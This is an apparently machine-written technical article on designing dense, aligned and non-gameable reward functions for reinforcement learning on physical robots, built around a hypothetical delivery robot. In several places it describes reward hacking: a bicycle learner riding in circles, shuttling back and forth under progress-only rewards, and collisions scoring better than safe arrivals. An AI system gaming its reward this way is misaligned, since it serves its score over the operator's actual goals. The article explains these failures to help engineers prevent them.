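# Dense, aligned and non-gameable reward functions for reinforcement learning on physical robots

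## Reward functions and learning on a physical robot

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions that earns a high numerical score. In robotics, the decisions are motor or steering commands, and the score comes from a reward function, a rule that gives the robot a number after each step. Engineers write this rule by hand or train a network to compute it. A learning algorithm then adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase the long-run sum of these numbers. Apart from any demonstrations or hard limits that engineers add, the reward function is the only part of training that reflects what the operator (the person or organisation the robot works for) wants.

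In an invented example, a wheeled delivery robot must carry a parcel 20 m down a corridor and then 10 m across a busy lobby to a reception desk. It drives at 1 m/s and picks a new speed and steering angle ten times a second, so an uninterrupted trip takes 30 seconds, or 300 steps.

### The learning loop

At each step the robot receives an observation made up of a camera image, a laser scan of distances and its wheel speeds. Its policy, the rule for choosing an action from an observation, outputs a speed and a steering angle. The motors carry out this action, and a tenth of a second later a new observation arrives and the reward function outputs a number. The learning algorithm records all of this and, immediately or later, changes the policy a little. When the robot reaches its destination, hits something or runs out of time, the episode ends and another can begin.

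Researchers usually model the loop as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction of the next state. In a lobby, a full state would include the robot's exact position, how slippery the floor is and the direction in which every visitor is about to walk, but the robot observes only part of this. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives the example of an image containing a door. The same image could come from many places in a building, and each place may require a different action. Engineers therefore give the policy the last few observations together, or use a recurrent network, which keeps a memory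 from step to step. Computing the reward can also require earlier observations. For example, whether the robot has just cut someone off depends on where both of them were a second or two ago, which a single snapshot may not show.

The algorithm tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ per step:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

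With γ = 0.99, Murphy calculates, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal is worth 0.86 if the goal is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so a shorter route scores slightly higher. As a rule of thumb, the robot looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to two seconds. At the start of the delivery robot's 300-step trip, a reward of 1 for arriving is worth about 0.74 if γ is 0.999, about 0.05 if γ is 0.99, and roughly two ten-millionths if γ is 0.95. Setting γ to 1 keeps the reward at its full value, but a robot that first wanders up and down the corridor then earns the same return as one that drives straight to the desk. The choice of γ therefore expresses how much the operator minds waiting.

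One common way to raise the return goes through a value function V(s), an estimate of the return that the robot will collect from state s onwards. After each step the algorithm corrects the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the robot has reached, and η is a small learning rate. Suppose the estimate for one spot in the corridor is 0.30 and the estimate for the next spot is 0.40, with no reward in between, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1. The bracket comes to 0.396 − 0.30 = 0.096, and the first estimate rises to 0.3096. Over many trips, such corrections spread the effect of a good or bad ending back to the places that led to it. To choose actions, the algorithm can keep a similar estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state and take the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly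 to raise the return. Model-based methods first learn to predict the next state and then plan with the predictions. The choice of method affects how much data training needs, but all of them are designed to maximize the same return, so a fault in the reward function gives any of them the wrong target.

No method can learn much about actions that the robot never tries, so algorithms include some exploration, for instance by taking a random action with a small probability ε. Random actions are harmless in a video game, but in the lobby they can make the robot swerve among visitors.

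### Online, offline and simulated experience

In online learning, the robot drives with the current policy, the algorithm uses that experience to update the policy, and the robot drives again. In offline learning, the algorithm uses logs that people, scripts or earlier policies have recorded, and the robot stands still during training. The third option is to train a policy in a simulator and then transfer it to the real robot, with or without further training there.

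*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers who had run many such experiments, gives figures for logged data, simulation and real-world practice on one task, in which a robot arm picks unfamiliar objects out of a bin. A policy trained only on logged data succeeded in 86% of its grasps, rising to 96% after a further 28,000 grasps of online practice. Another policy, trained only in simulation, succeeded in 70% of its grasps on the real arm, rising to 91% after 5,000 real grasps. In both cases, a fairly modest amount of practice on the real robot made up much of what the logs or the simulator had missed. However, these results are several years old, and a failed grasp over a bin harms nobody, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well a robot would perform in a lobby.

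Offline training can become unstable when the new policy favours situations and actions that are rare in the logs, because the algorithm then relies on estimates that no data have corrected. Training in simulation suffers from the reality gap, the mismatch between simulated and real physics and images. For legged robots, Ibarz and colleagues traced most of the error in the simulated physics to inaccurate motor models and to delays that the simulator left out. For a delivery robot, pedestrian behaviour would probably be harder to simulate than motors and delays.

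In robot navigation, *HALO* (2025), which trains reward models for camera-guided robots from human feedback, argues for offline learning because it avoids costly or unsafe online interaction. It also notes that hand-made reward functions often need several rounds of real-world training and testing, which brings back some of the interaction that offline learning was supposed to avoid.

The source of experience also limits which reward functions are usable. A simulator can compute a reward from its exact internal state. A slow program or a human annotator can score logged trips days later. Online learning that updates the policy while the robot drives needs the reward promptly, computed from what the robot and the building can sense.

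### What changes on hardware

Simulated robots can run faster than real time and in many copies at once, while a physical robot takes every step in real time. According to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), a structured review, most reinforcement-learning algorithms need millions of interactions to reach even a usable policy. For the delivery robot, one million steps would take about 3,300 trips, or 28 hours and 100 km of driving. If somebody needs a minute to bring the robot back after each trip, that adds 55 hours.

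Better algorithms cut these figures sharply. In the experience of Ibarz and colleagues, an off-policy algorithm, which can reuse data from older versions of the policy, needs roughly a tenth of the data that an on-policy one does, and model-based methods may save another factor of ten. They report a four-legged robot that learned to walk from two hours of real data with an off-policy method, and later work that needed only five minutes with a learned model. *SEVI* (2026) describes training on physical robots as feasible within practical time budgets when engineers combine such algorithms with demonstrations or earlier data, but adds that complex manipulation tasks can still require long sessions with a person watching, resetting or correcting the robot. Learning in hours is therefore realistic for some narrow tasks, but engineers can't count on it.

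Resetting a physical robot between trials can be difficult, whereas a simulator returns everything to its starting position with one command. In one of the walking experiments that Ibarz and colleagues review, people had to carry the robot back each time it reached the end of a 5 m workspace, and they stopped when their backs began to hurt. The experiment yielded only a few hours of data and fewer than 1,000 trials. The delivery robot is easier to reset because it can drive itself back and use the return journey as practice, but it still needs a person's help whenever it gets stuck between two chairs.

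A robot's hardware also changes during learning. Wear on the fingers of one grasping robot lowered its best policy's performance by about five percentage points within 800 grasps, and some walking policies stopped working after a few weeks because the robot had changed. In Markov decision process terms, the transition probabilities drift, so a falling return may come from a worn tyre as easily as from a bad update. Lighting can change too. The same researchers found that ceiling lights switching off at night had spoiled part of their camera data.

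Mistakes during training have physical consequences. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot in a position from which it can't continue its original plan. Around people, the worst outcome is injury. Engineers can handle part of this risk with limits set outside the learning algorithm. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, if the robot leaves a fixed safe region or range of motion, the attempt immediately ends as a failure and an automatic reset begins. A speed cap and a bumper switch could serve a similar purpose on the delivery robot. Such limits can make a collision less likely and less harmful, but they don't prevent the robot from stopping in the middle of a doorway.

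Delay is a subtler difficulty. In the standard formulation of reinforcement learning, the state does not change while the policy computes an action. A real robot keeps moving during that time, so its situation has changed slightly by the time it acts. When Ibarz and colleagues added delays to simulated walking and grasping tasks, two leading algorithms that had learned well without delay failed. Adding a short history of observations and actions to the policy's input was a simple remedy.

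The main problem for reward design is that a physical robot has no direct access to its true position or to a flag that marks a collision. The navigation reward in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) uses the distance to the goal, the heading error and the free space to the left and right. The policy was trained in the IsaacLab simulator, where these values can be read directly. A delivery robot has to estimate them from wheels that slip and a laser scan that picks up people's moving legs, and its sensors may not register a brush against somebody's coat. Any error in the estimates becomes an error in the reward that the algorithm trains on.

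### The delivery robot's operator and the three requirements

The operator of the delivery robot wants five things:

- The robot arrives at the reception desk with the parcel.
- It arrives soon.
- It touches nobody on the way.
- It does not block people's path or startle them.
- It stays off the wet floor, which moves about the lobby as the cleaner works.

The operator would judge the finished robot by a task metric, such as the number of safe arrivals per hundred trips. It is harder to turn the operator's list of wishes into a number ten times a second. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025), a work on training navigation models with reinforcement learning, offers a practical attempt. Its reward function gives 2,000 for reaching the goal and subtracts 200 for a collision and 10 for leaving the walkable area, each of which ends the episode. At every step it adds a small amount that grows as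 the robot nears the goal, and subtracts small amounts for closeness to obstacles, straying from a reference path and abrupt turns. These terms cover most of the operator's wishes in some form, provided that somebody updates the map of walkable floor whenever an area is being mopped. They cover the wish about startling people only indirectly, because they penalise closeness to any obstacle without distinguishing a visitor from a pillar.

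A reward function for learning on a real robot should ideally be dense, aligned and non-gameable. A dense reward distinguishes better steps from worse ones throughout the trip, whereas a sparse reward changes only at rare events such as arrival. An aligned reward ranks behaviours as the operator would. A reward is non-gameable if training, however long or intense, does not find behaviour that scores higher but serves the operator worse.

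These requirements can conflict. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, describes dense rewards as a way to speed up learning but warns that badly made ones lead to unintended behaviour and reward hacking (gaming). The robot can exploit any term added to help it learn.

Researchers disagree about whether a reward must be dense, aligned and non-gameable. Density is the easiest requirement to challenge. In *ENPIRE*, real robots practise tasks such as pin insertion with a binary reward that only distinguishes success from failure. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also on manipulation, attributes successful learning mainly to starting the robot from a wide range of states, and less to reward shaping, which adds terms to guide learning. However, its reward contains several dense terms, so the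 finding is better evidence that their exact weights matter little than that a robot can learn without them.

It may be impossible to design a reward function that can't be gamed, which is the third requirement. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning environments, presents rewards learned from human preferences as the modern way to avoid reward hacking. However, Ibarz and colleagues warned that a policy can exploit a learned reward even when people keep giving feedback and the reward model keeps training alongside the robot.

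## Dense feedback and the cost of robot time

A sparse reward, which changes only at rare events, often takes the form of 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step. *DISCOVER* (2025), a work on learning from sparse rewards, uses another:

r(s, a; g) = 0 if d(s, g) ≤ ε, and −1 otherwise

Here d(s, g) is the distance between the state s and the goal g, and ε is how close the robot must get to count as having arrived. A dense reward for the delivery robot could be the number of metres each step takes off the remaining route to the desk. Driving ahead at 1 m/s would then earn 0.1 per step, standing still 0, and reversing at the same speed −0.1.

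A reward given at every step can still be sparse. If the delivery robot receives −1 per step, ten times a second, the reward is the same whether it is driving towards the desk or away from it. Only the return, the sum of the rewards over the whole trip, shows how good the trip was.

### Exploration and credit assignment

A dense reward makes exploration and credit assignment easier. Exploration is hard under a sparse reward because the robot has to reach the goal at least once before the algorithm has a success to learn from. Credit assignment means working out which of the hundreds of steps before the robot reached the goal helped it get there.

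Random exploration can take a lot of robot time. Suppose the 20 m corridor is divided into 40 half-metre cells, with a wall behind the starting cell, and an untrained robot moves one cell forwards or backwards at random. It needs about 40² = 1,600 steps on average to reach the far end. At two steps a second, that takes 13 minutes, compared with 20 seconds to drive straight there. The average time depends heavily on how long the robot keeps to each random choice. If it picks a new direction ten times a second at the same speed, each step covers only 0.1 m, the corridor has 200 cells, and the average rises to 40,000 steps, or 67 minutes.

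The robot time needed grows much faster when the robot must make a series of correct choices. Suppose a trip includes ten two-way decisions, such as which side of a pillar to pass or which of two doors to take, and one mistake spoils the trip. A robot that guesses needs an average of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tries to get all ten right, which takes about 34 hours at two minutes a try. Never repeating a failed combination would only halve the average time, and every further decision doubles it. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the number of possible behaviours often grows exponentially with the length of an episode, so no algorithm can try them all.

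Now suppose the robot receives correct feedback after each decision, and a wrong decision ends the try. It fails at most once per decision, so it succeeds by the eleventh try, within 22 minutes. Few real rewards are that reliable, but the difference between 22 minutes and 34 hours explains why engineers want dense feedback on hardware.

Credit assignment remains a problem after the first arrival. Nearly half of the 1,600 random steps went backwards, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which ones. If all value estimates start at zero, the update from the previous section first raises the estimate for the last cell before the goal. If the robot then drives straight down the corridor each time, every run extends the change back by one cell, so the estimate for the starting cell doesn't change until the fortieth run. An off-policy algorithm can reduce the number of runs needed by replaying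 stored steps many times between them. Replay helps less when luck decides the outcome, for example when a visitor happens to step aside. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) also names credit assignment as the reason its sparse-reward versions of simulated robot-arm tasks were harder. With a reward for progress, each forward step in the corridor immediately scores higher than each backward one.

### A dense reward on real cars

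Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023), in *FastRLAP*, trained a radio-controlled car, a tenth the size of a real one, to race around indoor and outdoor courses using camera images. The task metric was lap time, which is available only once a lap. For training they used a reward that the car could compute ten times a second:

r = v · g/‖g‖ − C_stuck [car is stuck] − C_collide ‖a‖ [‖a‖ > A]

Here v is the car's velocity, g is the vector from the car to the next checkpoint, and a is its sideways acceleration. Each square bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the "speed-made-good", the component of velocity towards the checkpoint. A car driving straight towards the checkpoint at 3 m/s receives 3 per step, and one driving at the same speed but 60° off that line receives 1.5. Over a whole stretch, the sum of these rewards depends on the distance closed,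 regardless of speed. The car still benefits from driving faster because the discount factor γ is 0.99 and because it reaches the next stretch's rewards sooner.

A person drives one slow lap, and the system picks checkpoints from it, three or four for each indoor course. The next checkpoint can be as much as 40 m ahead and is usually out of sight, so the straight line to it may run through a wall. The policy has to learn the way around from images and collisions. On one outdoor course, it also learned to avoid tall grass because grass slowed the car down, even though the reward had no term for grass.

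The car detects a collision by a spike in sideways acceleration, and it counts as stuck if it has moved less than 0.5 m in three seconds. A short program then reverses it a little way with a random steering angle, and practice resumes without anyone touching it. The collision penalty is mild, and the time lost while reversing probably matters more. With the published coefficient of 0.2, a collision that registers 20 m/s² subtracts 4 points, slightly more than the reward for one step at the indoor speed limit of 3.5 m/s.

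Stachowicz and colleagues used prior data in two ways. Before practice, they trained the image-processing part of the network offline, with the same reward, on recordings of a different robot that people had driven slowly outdoors. During practice, they drew half of every training batch from the slow demonstration lap and half from the car's own driving.

The online phase typically took less than 20 minutes, although the car needed about 30 minutes to come close to human times on two of the courses. The human expert had the advantage of watching the car from outside. The times below are in seconds.

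| Course | Practice until first full lap | Slow demonstration lap | Best lap | Median of last five laps | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor A | 114 | 54 | 32.7 | 39.0 | 25 |
| Indoor B | 225 | 70 | 44.2 | 65.7 | 43 |
| Indoor C | 117 | 17 | 10.9 | 11.7 | 7 |
| Outdoor D | 196 | 43 | 17.1 | 22.7 | 18 |
| Outdoor E | 282 | 160 | 62.1 | 94.0 | 40 |

The best laps overstate the system's typical performance on the longer courses. On Indoor B, the car's typical late lap was only four seconds faster than the slow demonstration.

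These results show that a dense reward can work within a practical amount of robot time, but not how much of the speed comes from density. The researchers kept the reward and removed other parts of the system in turn. Without the demonstration lap, the car took 239 seconds to complete its first lap of Indoor C instead of 117, and its best lap was 16.0 seconds instead of 10.9. With an image network trained on ordinary photographs, it never beat the 17-second demonstration. A policy trained only offline, on 15 minutes of expert driving, never completed a lap. The dense reward was therefore much less effective without suitable prior data.

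In the three indoor runs, the car also hit something 82, 135 and 126 times, mostly early in practice. That is acceptable for a toy-sized car among walls and furniture, but not for a delivery robot among visitors. Stachowicz and colleagues note that the system does not explicitly handle safety and that larger vehicles would need it to. With a dense penalty that grows as the robot comes too close to someone, the algorithm can start learning before contact, whereas a penalty for contact alone can teach the robot only after it has touched somebody.

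### Minimum-time rewards

The strongest objection to dense rewards comes from experiments with sparse ones. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave their robots a reward of −1 at every step until they reached the goal, which ended the episode. They call this the minimum-time formulation because, without discounting, the policy that reaches the goal soonest earns the highest return. The engineer needs only a way to detect that the robot has reached the goal, and the reward has no guiding term that could favour the wrong route.

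An initial experiment compared three rewards on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to move its fingertip to a target, with 30 training runs for each reward. The dense reward was minus the distance to the target, or +1 inside it. The second reward was +1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere, and the third, the minimum-time reward, was −1 per step. Learning was fastest with the dense reward. The minimum-time runs learned more slowly and varied more than the dense-reward runs, but their final policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one, and stayed on it longer.

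On the hard version, the minimum-time policies even scored higher on the dense reward than the policies trained on it. Training on the dense reward had therefore not found the best policy for it, so the failure was at least partly one of learning and doesn't prove that the dense reward ranked behaviours wrongly. The formulations also differed in when episodes ended. Dense-reward episodes always ran for 1,000 steps, whereas a minimum-time episode ended when the fingertip came almost to rest on the target, and the arm may have learned to stop cleanly because of this rule.

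Vasan and colleagues then trained four physical robots from camera images, starting from random policies, with five runs on each robot. In the table, "chance arrivals" is the average number of times the untrained policy reached the goal in 20,000 steps.

| Robot and task | Chance arrivals | Training steps | Hours of robot experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create, a wheeled robot: approach a green sticky note | 18.8 | 100,000 | 1.25 |
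| Vector, a small wheeled robot: find its charger | 11 | 160,000 | 4.4 |
| UR5 arm: reach a red blob on a screen | 14.4 | 100,000 | 1.1 |
| Franka arm: bring the wrist camera close to a bean bag | 7.8 to 13.0 | 60,000 | 0.7 |

The hours exclude resets and battery charging. The Franka arm's 0.7 hours is calculated from the number of steps and the control rate of 25 per second, although the paper lists 1.1 hours. The paper summarises the training time as two to three hours, which fits three of the robots better than Vector. All four robots learned their tasks. On the physical robots, the researchers compared minimum-time policies with dense-reward policies only for the two arms, not the wheeled robots. The minimum-time policies were only marginally faster, so their large advantage in simulation mostly disappeared on hardware.

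The paper's rule of thumb is that the method needs an untrained policy that reaches the goal about ten times in 20,000 steps. At that rate, roughly one in eight training batches contains an arrival under the paper's settings. Engineers can test this in about half an hour before committing to a full run, and can raise the count by changing the time limit after which the robot resets. The limit should be long enough for the robot to reach the goal but short enough that it doesn't waste time in an uninformative corner. The Franka arm had 13.0 chance arrivals with a 6-second limit and 7.8 with a 30-second limit.

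The delivery robot would fail this test. Choosing a random direction ten times a second, it needs about 40,000 steps to get down the corridor and more to cross the lobby, so it would average less than half an arrival in 20,000 steps. If it started 2 m from the desk with a wall behind it, the same calculation would give 400 steps per arrival, or 50 arrivals in 20,000 steps. Its operator could start it there and move the starting point back as it improved. Vasan and colleagues tried a related curriculum on the two arms, tightening the definition of arrival during training, but they present it only as a demonstration.

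A reward of −1 per step can also make crashing score better than arriving safely. If a collision ends the trip with no extra penalty, a robot that crashes after two seconds scores −20, while one that arrives safely after 30 seconds scores −300. Vasan and colleagues avoided a similar loophole for timeouts by carrying penalties over from one attempt to the next. In their example, a robot that times out three times after 100 steps, loses 20 steps to each reset and then arrives in 25 steps has a return of −385. For a collision, the operator would have to subtract more than the total penalty for the longest acceptable trip.

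With a discount factor below 1, a reward of −1 per step and a reward of +1 on arrival rank policies identically but can lead to very different learning. A state n steps from the goal is worth γⁿ under the arrival reward and −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) under the step penalty, which is the first value multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), minus a constant. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) reports a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons for simple table-based Q-learning with every estimate starting at zero. Learning from the arrival reward can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states |S|, while learning from the step penalty takes at most on the order of |A||S|² steps, where |A| is the number of actions. Under the step penalty, the estimate for every action the robot has tried without success drops below zero, so the algorithm moves on to untried actions. Under the arrival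 reward, the estimates for those unsuccessful actions stay at zero, so the algorithm has no reason to prefer untried ones.

The step penalty's larger scale also matters because it widens the gap between action values. In an example from the same work with γ = 0.95, the best action's value exceeds the next best's by 0.0024 under the arrival reward and by 0.0485 under the step penalty. The second gap is about 20 times the first, as the factor 1/(1 − γ) predicts. The systematic push towards untried actions is probably weaker on a camera-guided robot than in a learner that stores its values in a table, because a neural network applies what it learns about one state to similar states.

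Later experiments on other tasks support parts of the case for sparse rewards, though none repeats the comparison on four robots. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. With a sparse reward of −1 per step and +100 on arrival, it learned more slowly than with a dense reward but reached the same final performance. Vasan and colleagues also found that learning was slower with sparse rewards, but here the sparse reward did not produce a better policy. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), the algorithm that Vasan and colleagues used learned five simulated sparse-reward tasks without resets at a time limit. On a physical ball-handling task, however, only one of the modifications tested made learning without resets possible.

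A robot can also learn to reach goals from failed trips. Hindsight experience replay relabels a failed episode as if a place the robot did reach had been the goal. A delivery trip that ended at the coffee machine becomes a successful example of driving there, and a policy that takes its destination as an input can learn from it. *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework* (2025) uses this method in simulated navigation. Its robots sometimes have to move away from the goal to line up with it, and a reward based on straight-line distance would penalise this. The engineers therefore chose a reward of −1 per step, with an extra penalty for coming within 5 cm of an obstacle. In *RoboBallet* (2025), which plans reaching movements for several robot arms, relabelling did about as well as a carefully tuned dense reward. Vasan and colleagues point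 out that relabelling is harder when the robot must recognise the goal in an image. Relabelling also doesn't help the delivery robot learn not to startle people.

### Demonstrations and pretrained policies

The exploration figures above assume a robot that starts by guessing. If a policy already makes each of the ten two-way choices correctly 90% of the time, it gets all ten right in 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of tries. The expected wait for a success then falls from 34 hours to about six minutes, with no change to the reward. Engineers can get such a policy by using demonstrations or by starting from a vision-language-action model, a network trained on images, text and robot recordings to turn camera images and an instruction into actions.

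*BEE* (2026) starts from a pretrained policy but still uses different kinds of reward for different tasks. For phone charging, snack hanging and bowl placing, two on real robots and one in simulation, the reward is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. For aligning a cloth with a target region, also on a real robot, it uses a dense reward for each improvement in alignment, measured from camera images.

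In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence used a minimum-time reward to train two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The reward is −1 for each step until the episode ends, then 0 for success or a large negative constant for failure. The espresso task allows 200 seconds at 50 commands a second, so a single judgement of success or failure covers up to 10,000 commands. A random policy would almost certainly never succeed, but this one had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then on demonstrations of the particular task. People also corrected some of its later attempts.

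Amin and colleagues also turn the sparse verdict into step-by-step feedback, using learned predictions rather than a denser reward to assign credit to individual actions. They train a value function on recorded episodes to predict, from the camera images, how many steps remain until success. An action's advantage is the reward collected over the next few steps plus the change in predicted value. If the prediction falls from 100 steps remaining to 80 over ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = +10, where −10 is the reward for those ten steps. The advantage is positive because the robot got ten steps further than predicted. If the robot instead drops the cup and the prediction rises to 150, the advantage is −60. The policy trains on all the data, with a label showing whether each action's advantage is above or below a threshold, and at run time it receives the "better" label as an input.

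On the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company reported these results itself and compared them with earlier versions of its system, so they don't show how a hand-written dense reward would have performed.

A pretrained policy can also act as a temporary guide. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026), a vision-language-action model steers a new policy's actions in the same direction as the model's own early in training. This guidance stops once rewards start to improve, so the new policy can outperform the model. The approach targets tasks with sparse or badly shaped rewards. The policies were trained in simulation and ran on a real arm without further learning.

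A dense reward helps less once a policy succeeds fairly often. *WoVR* (2026) improves pretrained manipulation policies inside a learned simulator. It compares a sparse reward from a small network that recognises success with a dense reward from a large vision-language model that scores progress. The dense reward gave faster improvement at first, but both led to similar final performance. Generating practice episodes took about three times as long with the larger model, and *WoVR* adopted the sparse reward.

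*AtomicRL* (2026) found that dense rewards can even hurt at that stage. On long simulated manipulation tasks, using its new learning algorithm, rewards for finishing subtasks led to better policies than rewards for progress at every step. Its explanation is that dense feedback guides exploration while successes are rare, but later dilutes the signal from finishing the task and draws the policy towards small local gains. It therefore gives the dense term a large weight at the start of training and steadily reduces that weight, so the reward for finishing the task dominates by the end.

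## Adding dense feedback without changing the task

A dense reward can change which behaviour scores highest. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 m radius, collecting reward while heading towards the goal and losing nothing while heading back. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes the original passage, which places the circles around the starting point, although some later accounts place them around the goal.

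### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward, and found a form that avoids them. The engineer first chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a score, such as minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

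F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the robot trains on r + F instead of the original reward r. The theorem says that r + F and r have exactly the same optimal policies.

The proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards over a trip of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero if the trip ends in a state with zero potential. It also shrinks to zero if the trip goes on forever, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the trip began, so the robot's actions can't change it.

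Shaping therefore shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022). This preserves the ranking of all policies, including suboptimal ones, which matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the relation Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for the optimal action values. The value of every action available in a state changes by the same amount, so shaping doesn't change which action is best.

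Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward of any other form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that this result holds only when the engineer assumes nothing about the environment or the original reward. A bonus of another form may be harmless in a particular building, but the engineer has to check each case.

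### Five metres from the goal

Suppose the delivery robot starts 5 m from the desk and moves 1 m closer with each step. Let Φ be minus the distance to the desk in metres, and let γ = 0.99. The first step earns 0.99 × (−4) − (−5) = 1.04, and the next four earn 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1. After discounting, the five rewards add up to exactly 5, which is −Φ(s₀).

Now suppose the robot moves back and forth between 5 m and 4 m forever. Each step forward earns 1.04 and each step back earns 0.99 × (−5) − (−4) = −0.95. A round trip therefore earns 1.04 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0995. Discounting multiplies the value of each successive round trip by 0.9801, so the total is 0.0995/(1 − 0.9801) = 5. A robot that stays at 5 m earns 0.05 per step, which also adds up to 5 with discounting.

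The table compares this with two other ways of rewarding progress. One gives +1 for each metre gained and nothing for metres lost, as in the bicycle experiment. The other also gives −1 for each metre lost, without the factor γ.

| Behaviour | Potential-based shaping | Gains only | Gains minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the desk | 5.00 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| Shuttle for ever | 5.00 | 50.25 | 0.50 |
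| Stand still for ever | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |

Under potential-based shaping, differences in total score between the three behaviours come only from the original reward. If that reward is +1 on arrival, driving straight to the desk scores 5.96 and the other two score 5. If it is −1 per step, driving straight there scores 0.10 and the others score −95.

Under the gains-only reward, shuttling earns far more than going straight to the desk. The operator could raise the reward for arriving, but it would have to exceed about 49, because a robot 1 m from the desk can still earn 49.75 by shuttling there. With γ = 0.999 it would have to exceed about 499, and without discounting no finite reward would be enough.

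An agent can't exploit the small positive value of a round trip under potential-based shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains that individual steps round a loop may earn positive shaping rewards even though looping gains nothing over the alternatives. The shaping rewards round every loop have to add up to zero only when there is no discounting, and lecture slides from Brown University (2024) use this zero-sum case to introduce the idea.

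Engineers often use the version that subtracts losses. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a set of simulated navigation tasks, the progress reward is the previous distance minus the current one, multiplied by a constant. This equals the potential-based form when γ is 1. With discounting, a metre gained now counts for slightly more than one lost a step later, so shuttling back and forth scores 0.50 while standing still scores 0. That is small compared with the 4.90 for driving to the desk, but it could matter when the way is blocked and the robot should stay still.

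*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that giving a milestone bonus only once stops the robot from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which route the robot prefers. Suppose the operator gives −1 per step, and the route through the lobby door takes 300 steps while a service passage takes 280. A single bonus of 50 at the lobby door raises the longer route's total to −250, above the service passage's −280. If the engineer instead raises the potential by 50 once the robot has passed the door, and sets it to zero on arrival at the desk, the robot loses the 50 when it arrives. The longer route then totals −300, so the service passage still scores higher.

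Ng and colleagues tested a potential of this kind in a grid world where the learner had to visit four numbered flags in order and then a goal. The potential used the number of flags already visited to estimate how much of the journey remained. The state had to include that number because the best move from a given square depends on how many flags the learner has visited.

### How an episode ends

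The proof holds only if the potential is zero wherever an episode stops. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what can go wrong otherwise. From a state with potential 0, the robot can step to an ending with reward 0 and potential 1,000, or to one with reward 100 and potential 10. With γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are 990 and 109.9, so the robot learns to choose the ending with no reward. Any γ above 10/99, or about 0.10, leads to the same choice. Setting the potential of both endings to zero solves the problem. Removing the shaping reward from the last step does not, because the states just before the two endings may have similarly unequal potentials.

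Collisions also end the episode, so they can earn a large shaping reward. With Φ equal to minus the distance, suppose the robot drives 1 m towards the desk and then hits a chair while still 4 m away. The potential jumps from −4 to 0, so the crash earns a shaping reward of +4, about four times as much as a good step forward. The shaping total is 1.04 + 0.99 × 4 = 5, the same as for a safe arrival. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) works through a similar case in a grid world with lava, using the straight-line distance to the goal divided by the starting distance. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns at most 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5.

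The theorem still holds, because the original reward distinguishes a crash from an arrival. But in its first hours, a learner has poor estimates of future reward, and the most rewarding single step it finds may be a collision. On hardware, the operator would want the original reward to include a collision penalty clearly larger than this lump.

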